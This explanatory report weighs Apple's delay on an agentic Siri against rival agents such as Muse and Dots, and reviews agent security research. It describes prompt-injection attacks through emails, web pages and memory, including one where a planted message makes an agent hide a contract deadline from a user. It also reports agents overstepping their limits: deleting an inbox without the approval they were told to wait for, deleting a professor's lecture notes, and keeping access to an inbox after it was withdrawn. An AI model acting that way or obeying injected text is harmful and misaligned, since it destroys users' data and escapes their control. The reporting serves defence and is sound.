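Owners choose what a Dot may do on its own and can pause it at any time, according to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*. They can also write custom rules, and OpenAI runs a separate check before a Dot acts, according to its *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026). The ChatGPT app lists what a Dot is working on and monitoring, so its owner can remove a task. Keverenge (2026) reported in *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* that a Dot can fill in saved passwords with permission and, in the United States, pay through ChatGPT Wallet.

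Permission to log in may last longer than people expect. After you approve a login, the Dot stays signed in until the website ends the session or you clear its cookies, according to Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026). If you let a Dot sign in to the boot shop's website on day 1, it could still be signed in on day 15. That is convenient if you need a refund, but Ternus said people must understand this kind of access before they grant it.

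Because both agents run on servers, they avoid some of the obstacles Siri faces. The time limit on app actions doesn't apply to a browser in a data centre, and a Dot can visit a shop's website even if the shop has built nothing for Siri. But a server can't access the photos on your phone. When the shop asks for proof of postage on day 17, you would probably have to find the picture of the receipt and send it to the Dot yourself, unless you had already connected the Dot to your photo storage.

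### Grok Bot, Claude Duet and Google

Gurman also named Grok as a competitor. MacDailyNews' *Apple explores agentic AI for Siri* (2026) identifies the product as Grok Bot, from SpaceXAI, the AI business of Elon Musk's SpaceX. Prior groups it with Muse and Dots as agents that have built "meaningful audiences", but gives no audience figures. The coverage of Gurman's report doesn't explain what Grok Bot does unattended or when it asks permission, so it adds little to the comparison.

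Claude Duet is the nearest equivalent from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. It launched as a research preview, a version released early to learn how people use it, so it was officially less finished than the other two when it appeared. Like Muse, it had not reached European consumers by early December.

Montoro lists Google among the companies that already offer autonomous agents but names no product. Google matters here mainly because it competes with Apple for people's attention while its Gemini technology underlies the models that would run an agentic Siri. Apple can therefore build an agent without first developing a leading model, but it must pay Google, which might prefer people to use its own agent.

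### Downloads, tests and regular use

By the end of September, Muse had led the free-app chart in Apple's American App Store for two weeks, with more than 3.4 million downloads by Sensor Tower's estimate, according to IT之家's *Meta Muse爆火，美银警示AI智能体或冲击苹果服务业务收入* (2026). Downloads don't measure continued use, however, because someone who tries Muse once counts the same as someone who uses it every day.

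Gene Munster of Deepwater Asset Management gives the largest figure for regular use. According to Prior, Munster estimates that roughly 20 million people worldwide already rely on personalised agents, and that the number could reach a billion within a few years. Prior doesn't explain how Munster reached either number or what he counts as an agent.

The first number is possible but hard to reconcile with the others. Muse had 3.4 million downloads six weeks earlier, and most people who wanted a personal Dot in early November had to pay at least $100 a month. Muse could have grown very fast, or gained many users in WhatsApp, who aren't counted in app downloads. Munster may also be counting older or more technical agents. Even 20 million users would be fewer than one for every hundred active Apple devices.

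Reaching a billion users would take a fiftyfold increase, which over three years means doubling about every six months. Consumer software has occasionally grown that fast, but usually when it was free and took a few seconds to learn. People may be slower to give an agent access to their inbox and bank card.

Reviews contain more information about quality, but little about reliability. Casey Newton of the newsletter Platformer tried a Dot on ordinary office work before its release, as summarised in *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026). The Dot declined a radio interview that clashed with his schedule, drafted an email to a lawyer, and helped complete an insurance broker's form by finding the lease and searching city websites. Newton called it highly capable and was more impressed with it than with the other agents he had tried.

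Another reviewer, Radochia (2026), tried both agents in *I tested Meta Muse and ChatGPT Dots* and decided to stay "for now" with Muse, which is free. He still finds the AI tools on his smartphone useless, but became interested in the new agents, which he considers easier to use.

These reports are encouraging, but they come from professional technology writers. Newton's jobs each had a clear end, and he called his testing limited. A 20-step refund is harder for the reasons set out in the last section, which also apply to Meta's and OpenAI's agents. Apple's rivals have shown that they can ship an agent that people like, which Apple has not, but they have yet to publish how often their agents finish a job that lasts three weeks.

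### Why delay could hurt Apple

After the November earnings call, Munster named personal agents as the biggest risk to Apple's ecosystem. He is an investor in Apple and would lose money if he were right, which makes his warning somewhat more credible than the same remark from a competitor, but investors also use public comments to push companies in a direction they like. Wamsi Mohan, an analyst at Bank of America, described the risk in more detail in a note to investors on 29 September. *BofA America says Meta’s Muse highlights a new risk* (Mendes, 2026) and IT之家 both reported on the note.

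Mohan argues that Apple could keep every iPhone sale and still lose the business that passes through the phone. Suppose you want a hotel in Lisbon. Today Apple can earn money when you search in Safari, because Google pays it for searches, or when you install a booking app after seeing an advertisement in the App Store. If you ask Muse instead, it can use Meta's computers to book through Expedia and pay with PayPal. Apple earns nothing from that booking, while Meta takes a cut for choosing the seller.

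The loss would be smaller than it sounds, because Apple doesn't charge its App Store commission on hotel rooms or boots. On purchases like these, it would lose mainly search and advertising money and some Apple Pay fees. Digital subscriptions matter more, because Apple takes a share of many of them and an agent could just as easily sign you up on the seller's website.

Apple's shares fell by more than 2.5 percent that day, and IT之家 links the fall to the note. But OpenAI unveiled Dots on the same day, so it is hard to tell whether investors were reacting to the note, to Dots, or to something else.

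Gurman has also argued that within a year, millions of people could be so used to rival platforms that Apple would find it harder to make money from its own agent, according to Scott (2026), in *Rival AI Habit Formation Poses Longer-Term Threat To Apple*. An agent becomes more useful as it learns its owner's preferences and gains access to more accounts. Keverenge recommends a Dot to people who already work in ChatGPT because it can use what ChatGPT remembers about them. After a year, such a person might have a dozen standing tasks that they would have to set up again in Siri.

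Gurman goes further in a passage that Hackett (2026) quotes in *I'll Eat My HomeView*. After trying Muse Charm, a device Meta built around its agent, Gurman expects agents to replace many touch-based apps, apart from those for things like video and games. He calls the grid of app icons one of the "relics of a different era". Hackett replies that he will eat his HomeView if most people think of the iPhone as a relic in five years.

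Gurman also reported Ternus's frustration. There is no sign that he invented the meeting because he thinks Apple is in danger, but since he is "increasingly convinced" that agents will replace apps, he may find sources who want Apple to hurry more interesting than those who don't.

Mohan adds that Apple normally makes one major software release a year, while an agent's developer can improve it daily. Updates such as iOS 27.3 narrow that gap but don't close it.

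### Why Apple may have time

All these agents work on an iPhone. Someone who loves Muse doesn't need to switch phones, so they will still be an Apple customer when Apple releases its own agent. Apple could put that agent on hundreds of millions of phones with one software update. Meta and OpenAI have to persuade people one at a time to install an app, and in OpenAI's case to pay for it.

Siri would also need less time to learn about a late adopter, because that person's messages, photos and calendar are already on the phone. Mohan thinks Apple's privacy record would help it persuade people to trust an agent with sensitive tasks. He kept his recommendation to buy the shares and still expects Apple to win in on-device AI.

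Apple's control over permissions and the App Store is less useful than it looks. Apple can stop another company's app from reading your messages on the iPhone, but it can't stop a Dot from opening your email on OpenAI's computers once you give it the password. Removing Muse from the App Store would annoy many customers and probably attract antitrust regulators, and people could still reach it through WhatsApp.

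Apple's control can also put people off. In *Apple and a Hacker's Future*, Thompson (2026) writes that he was happy for years inside Apple's closed system, which critics call a walled garden, but that with AI its protections "feel like limitations". He holds this view even though his own computer had been hacked, as he reports at the start of the essay.

Apple's defenders usually say that it often enters a market late and does well, as it did with the iPod and the Apple Watch. Apple was early with Siri, which it brought to the iPhone in 2011, years before Amazon's Alexa, but it got little lasting benefit. These examples show that the order of arrival doesn't decide the result. They are a weaker guide to agents, because a new iPod owner could copy her music onto it in an afternoon, and nobody has shown that an agent's memory of a person will transfer as easily.

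Muse is some evidence in Apple's defence. In *What Meta Got Right With Muse*, product designer Polat (2026) argues that nothing in Muse is fundamentally new. He says its parts had existed for over a year in products that required some tinkering, and that Meta succeeded by combining them well and marketing them. If he is right, Meta was also a latecomer and won with the skills Apple is best known for. But Polat thinks Muse may have put Meta in the lead.

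Apple seems unlikely to lose many iPhone customers over a delay of about a year. It could lose some of the money that people spend through their phones, and that loss would be harder to reverse if those people had given a rival agent their logins and payment details. The risk to the phone itself would grow if devices like Muse Charm became popular. Gurman writes that OpenAI has such a device, built around Dots, coming next year.

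### What would show who is right

iPhone sales won't settle the argument, because Mohan's warning allows for every sale to continue. Retention would tell us much more. If most people who installed Muse in September are still giving it standing tasks in the spring, and have let it use their email and a payment card, then the habit Gurman describes is forming. If they tried it for a fortnight and went back to their apps, Apple has lost very little by waiting. Neither downloads nor chart positions can distinguish these cases, so Meta would have to publish the number of people who use Muse each week.

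Apple's financial results will later help test Mohan's account. Slower growth in revenue from search and the App Store, while iPhone sales stayed strong, would fit it quite well, though a court ruling or a change in Google's payments could produce the same pattern. By the time the pattern appeared in the results, many of the habits would already have formed.

When Apple releases an agent, the most direct test will be whether people with working Dots move their tasks to Siri within a few months. If they do, switching is easy and Apple's late start did little harm. Munster was right to worry if they keep the Dot and use Siri only for simple tasks such as setting timers.

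## Security and privacy risks of an agent on a phone

Apple has publicly made an argument much like the one attributed to Federighi. Its June statement *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026), which quotes him, explains why Siri AI would not come to iPhones in the European Union. The Digital Markets Act (DMA) requires large platforms to open up to competitors. Apple said that under the regulators' reading of the act, any company's assistant could read and send messages, make purchases and act inside any app "without a user's ongoing visibility and control". It added that researchers had already hijacked AI systems to steal passwords and photos.

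Apple had an interest in stressing the danger because it was arguing against giving these powers to competitors. But an agentic Siri would have much the same powers. An assistant that writes to a shop at three in the morning is acting without its owner watching, whichever company made it. Research from 2026 mostly supports Apple's argument, and that argument is also a reason for caution about Apple's own agent.

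### How a stranger's email becomes an instruction

A language model receives the text of an email in the same stream as its user's request, as Sullivan explains, and may treat that text as a command, whereas a mail app only displays it. Prompt injection attacks exploit this. The attacker doesn't need your password or phone, only a way to get text to your assistant, and anyone can send you an email or a calendar invitation.

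Apple's *Secure your app* (2026), a session for developers, describes two ways an attacker can misuse an agent. The attacker may change the details of an action you requested, so that a message for your mother goes to a stranger, or trigger one you never requested, such as deleting photos when you only wanted to plan a party. Apple's engineers call solving the problem "an active research area", and they advise developers on reducing the risk because nobody yet knows how to remove it.

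The programmer Simon Willison calls the most dangerous combination of capabilities the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to text from strangers, and a way to send information out. Removing any one of these makes data theft much harder. An attacker may still fool an assistant that reads your mail, but if the assistant can't send anything out, it can't pass on what it reads. Apple broadens the third capability to include any action with consequences, since an attacker can do harm by deleting your data without seeing it.

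Siri AI already has all three, but the user is usually present when it reads text written by a stranger. An agent that checks the inbox every morning would read whatever had arrived with nobody watching. Natalie Shapira, a security researcher at Northeastern University, told Sullivan that autonomous agents "significantly expand the attack surface", meaning the number of places where an attacker can get in.

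An attacker can also target an agent through its memory. Apple gives the example of the label on a kitchen timer. If an attacker gets an instruction into the label, it stays on the phone, and Siri may read it the next time someone asks for a list of timers. An agent following a refund for three weeks would keep a much longer record and reread it every day.

### What happened when researchers attacked agents

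*MobileWorldSafety* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) is the test closest to an agentic Siri. The researchers gave six AI models 142 tasks in 13 Android apps, including mail, calendar, messaging, maps and shopping. The user's request was always innocent, but the researchers had planted harmful instructions in something the agent would come across, such as an email, a web page or an invoice. They then checked the phone for signs of harm, such as an email sent to the attacker's address. Another AI model judged the unclear cases.

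When the agents reached the planted text, the share of tasks in which the attacks at least partly succeeded ranged from 40.4 percent for MAI-UI-8B, a small model specialised in operating screens, to 66.9 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. The rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 47.5 percent. MAI-UI-8B failed before reaching the planted text in 53 of the 142 tasks, so it may have been too unreliable for the attacks to be tested properly.

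Attacks through emails and text messages worked well against all the general-purpose models, which is a concern for an agent that would often read emails from shops. Instructions hidden in data from connected tools worked least well. Siri gets much of its information from apps in a structured form, so it may be slightly safer than agents that read the screen, although the body of an email is still text written by a stranger in either case.

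The researchers then warned two of the models to treat everything they found in the apps as untrusted.

| Model | Warned? | Attack succeeded | Task finished safely | Task abandoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | No | 51.6% | 46.8% | 1.6% |
| Qwen3.5 | Yes | 37.0% | 47.2% | 15.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | No | 57.9% | 38.1% | 4.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Yes | 41.5% | 43.1% | 15.4% |

The warning cut the rate of successful attacks by a little over a quarter, mostly because the agents gave up more often. Giving up is better than sending your bank statement to a criminal. But every task contained an attack, so the figures don't show how often a warned agent would abandon a harmless task, such as a refund.

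*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition run with several AI companies and the British and American governments' AI institutes. In it, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models in 41 scenarios. An attack counted only if the agent did the harmful thing and its final answer gave no sign of it. In one scenario, the user asks for urgent emails, and a fake marketing message gets the agent to mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of a summary that looks ordinary to the user.

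Every model was vulnerable to some of the attacks, with success rates ranging from 0.5 percent of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. More capable models were only slightly more resistant.

Those rates are far below the phone study's, but they measure something different. The competition counted every attempt, including people's early failures, and required the agent to hide what it had done. The phone study counted prepared tasks, included partial successes, and gave the models no safety instructions in the main test. Neither study tested Siri. Both found a Gemini model the most vulnerable, which is a mild concern for Apple because it derives models from Gemini, but Apple has changed those models and added its own safeguards. The models in both studies date from 2025 or early 2026, and newer ones may well do better.

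### What laboratory rates leave out

Dziemian and colleagues call their results an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are within a single turn, because competitors could read the whole conversation before writing their text and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. A criminal usually wouldn't have these advantages. Dziemian and colleagues also say the results don't estimate how often real attacks happen. Most emails aren't attacks, so the results don't mean that 40 percent of people with a phone agent will be robbed.

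In other respects, ordinary use could be worse than the tests. The competition gave each attacker one message, while somebody pretending to be a shop could write to a refund agent for weeks and adjust to its replies. Even a success rate of one in 200 could be dangerous, because an attacker can reuse the attempt that worked, and hundreds of millions of iPhones would run much the same agent. Apple could correct the weakness on all of them at once, but only after finding out about it.

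*BrowseSafe++* (2026), a test set for AI agents that use a web browser, contains 32,187 items with injections that appeared on live web pages between September 2025 and September 2026. This shows that people are attempting real attacks, but not what share of pages is dangerous. Of the 16 models tested on detecting the attacks, even leading ones raised many false alarms. A specialised detector was more accurate overall, and much cheaper and faster. If an agent is handling a refund, a false alarm could make it refuse to read the shop's reply and delay the money.

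### Agents that go wrong without an attacker

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, gave the open-source agent OpenClaw access to her real inbox. According to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026), she told it to suggest what to archive or delete and wait for her approval before acting. The agent had followed this routine for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was much bigger, and the agent apparently lost the instruction to wait when it condensed the mail to fit its working memory. When it started deleting emails, she couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer.

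Yue's job is to make AI systems do what people want, so inexperience is a poor explanation for the episode. The agent behaved well on a small inbox for weeks, but that was little guide to how it would behave on her own. Tests on simulated inboxes, which Apple will surely use, may be unreliable for the same reason.

On 4 November, William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Anthropic's Claude to renumber some pages. Claude deleted his syllabus and a year of lecture notes, according to *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026). Baude got them back because he stored the files in Dropbox, which had kept earlier versions that Claude couldn't reach.

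Stories like these spread because they are dramatic, so we can't infer from them how common such failures are. SmarterArticles also reports an October study by researchers at Northeastern University and Carnegie Mellon, in which agents exceeded the authority their users had given them in 19.2 percent of test runs, out of thousands. An overstep can be anything from adding an unwanted calendar entry to emptying an inbox, so we can't infer from the rate how much harm to expect. But it does suggest that Apple would have a problem to solve even if none of the emails an agent read were malicious.

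### Permissions and confirmations

Apple can limit what an agent can access, and iPhone owners can already restrict Siri's access themselves. *How to Limit What Apple's New Siri AI Can Access* (Klosowski, 2026), written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, explains how. An agent handling a refund needs the shop's emails and a photo of the receipt, but not your health records. If it can read your mail, though, it will probably also see mail from strangers, which could contain an attack. Narrow permissions therefore reduce what an attacker can steal more than they reduce the chance of an attack.

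An agent must also lose access to data when the user withdraws permission. Testers of Instinct, an invitation-only assistant, found that it still brought up a user's inbox hours after the user had withdrawn access, according to The AI Downside's *Instinct's AI Assistant Sent an Email Nobody Approved* (2026).

OpenAI has tried a much blunter restriction. *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the mode turns off live browsing, deep research and the agent itself. This removes one part of the trifecta, but also most of what people want from an agent. Siri had a smaller restriction of this kind during the summer's testing. It refused to read web links that people pasted in, according to *Apple is making Siri AI say no more clearly* (KNTS). Apple gave no reason, but just opening a link can leak data, because the web address can contain it.

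Siri's existing confirmations stop it just before it acts but don't limit what it can access. The system decides whether to ask for confirmation based on the action's inherent risk and the current context. Apple recommends building on fixed checks like these because ordinary software enforces them, so an attacker who has fooled the model still can't get past them.

The owner, who is often busy, may still approve what the attacker wants. Among user reports of failed delegation, *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) found 276 in which agents took a consequential or hard-to-reverse step without asking and 81 in which they asked needlessly. That suggests today's agents ask too little, although people are more likely to report a deleted inbox than an unnecessary prompt. An agent with ten standing tasks would ask more often than one handling a single refund, and its owner might soon approve requests without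 paying much attention.

The competition's hidden attacks suggest that a hijacked agent could also disguise a theft as a reminder if it writes its own description of what you are approving. The confirmation should therefore show the real recipient and attachments, copied from the action itself.

### Telling the owner's words from everyone else's

One defense is to label outside text and instruct the model not to obey it. Apple recommends this technique, which it calls "spotlighting", but acknowledges that an attacker can write text that cancels the label. Apple also says that it used some of the protections from the session in Siri AI, but does not specify which. A similar warning in the phone study left about 40 percent of attacks working.

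Developers can also remove sensitive details before the model sees them, so it can't leak them. This works well for card numbers, but a refund agent needs the order number and the shop's emails.

For a standing task, it would be safer to set the limits before the agent reads anything from outside. On day 1 you could approve the address from your order confirmation, and ordinary software could then block mail to anyone else for the next three weeks. An attacker might still influence what the agent writes, but the email would go only to the shop. These limits make the agent less flexible. If the shop passes the case to a payment company on day 17, the agent has to ask you before emailing that company.

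### Why Private Cloud Compute doesn't solve this

When a model runs on the phone, less data leaves it for others to collect. The EFF wants companies to process the content of people's messages only on the device when an AI summarises them, but its staff found Apple's and Google's documentation too poor to establish what happens in practice. NowSecure (2026), a mobile-security company, notes that even Apple's on-device model is open to prompt injection from untrusted content already on the phone. An agent's planning would probably happen on servers anyway. Apple says in *Apple Intelligence Management*, a thread on its developer forum, that it offers organisations no way to allow only the on-device features.

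Apple uses Private Cloud Compute, which keeps no user data, to protect requests processed on servers. No employee has special access to look inside while a request runs. The design also aims to stop anyone from singling out a particular person's requests, and outside researchers can inspect the software. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes how the company extended these rules to Google's data centres. An iPhone will send data only to software that Apple has approved, and a permanent ledger records every piece of Google hardware involved.

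This is an unusually strong design, though Apple was still phasing in the full protections at Google over the summer. Sullivan pointed out in June that until researchers could inspect the new arrangement, users largely had to take Apple's word that the data passing through it was secure.

But these privacy protections only cover who can see your data while a model works on it. Suppose a fake email gets the agent to send your bank statement to a stranger. The model reads the statement on a sealed server, where neither Apple nor Google can see it, and the server deletes it afterwards. Your phone still emails the statement to the stranger, because you authorised the assistant that issued the command, and no privacy promise has been broken.

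Apple depends on the same imperfect methods as everyone else to prevent this kind of misuse. The reported caution about security therefore looks reasonable, and Ternus's remark about people understanding the access they grant has more substance than it seemed to have when he made it on an earnings call.

### Delay has costs too

People who want an agent don't have to wait for Apple. Many have already let agents organise inboxes full of emails and texts, according to Scripps News' *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share* (2026). Some of those agents have much worse terms than Siri. Instinct's terms include a perpetual licence to store users' data and train on it, according to The AI Downside. Apple itself lets iOS 27 users choose Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT or Grok for Siri and writing tools, with each company's own privacy policy applying, as Gadget Hacks reports. If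 Apple waits until 2028, much of the data it wanted to protect may be on other companies' servers.

This argument is strong on privacy, where Apple would probably do better than most rivals, but weaker on hijacking, because nobody has shown that an Apple agent would resist attacks better than Muse or Dots. A failure at Apple would also affect more people, including many who never chose an agent and only accepted an update.

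Apple's record in Europe suggests how slowly it might move if it set its own schedule. It designed an intermediary called Trusted System Agent that would let other companies' assistants use the same features as Siri, and it wanted to introduce it gradually over 18 months. Apple says the European Commission refused. The long schedule may reflect engineering difficulty, a wish to delay competitors, or quite possibly both.

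### What Apple could release early

Apple could release some of the agent's abilities sooner than others. It could soon release a Siri that watches for events and notifies you. This Siri would read your mail, including mail from strangers, but it couldn't send messages, buy things, delete anything or open links. The worst an attacker could do is make it tell you something false, such as that your refund had arrived. Believing this could cost you money, but you can check your bank account. Letting Siri draft messages is nearly as safe, as long as you see the real recipient and attachments before anything is sent.

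Tidying up is suitable for an early release if the agent can only archive or move things, and if the phone keeps copies for about a month that the agent can't change or delete. Such copies saved Baude's notes. Apple should also provide a stop button, which Yue lacked, that works from the phone even if the agent doesn't respond to commands.

Replies sent without the user's approval need more care. If the recipient is fixed on day 1 and attachments aren't allowed, they seem safe enough to try with a small group of volunteers, and Apple could learn from the mistakes before offering the feature to everyone.

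Apple shouldn't yet let Siri contact new people, spend money, permanently delete anything or change a password without asking the user each time. It also shouldn't let an agent with access to the inbox browse the web without restrictions. Better models alone probably won't make these features safe, because capability was only weakly correlated with resistance to attacks in the competition. Apple would therefore need fixed limits that hold even when an attacker has fooled the model.

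For the boots, this would mean that Siri watches for the money, drafts the complaint on day 15 and finds the photo of the receipt on day 17. You would have to press send twice in three weeks, a small effort to keep a stranger from seeing your bank statement.
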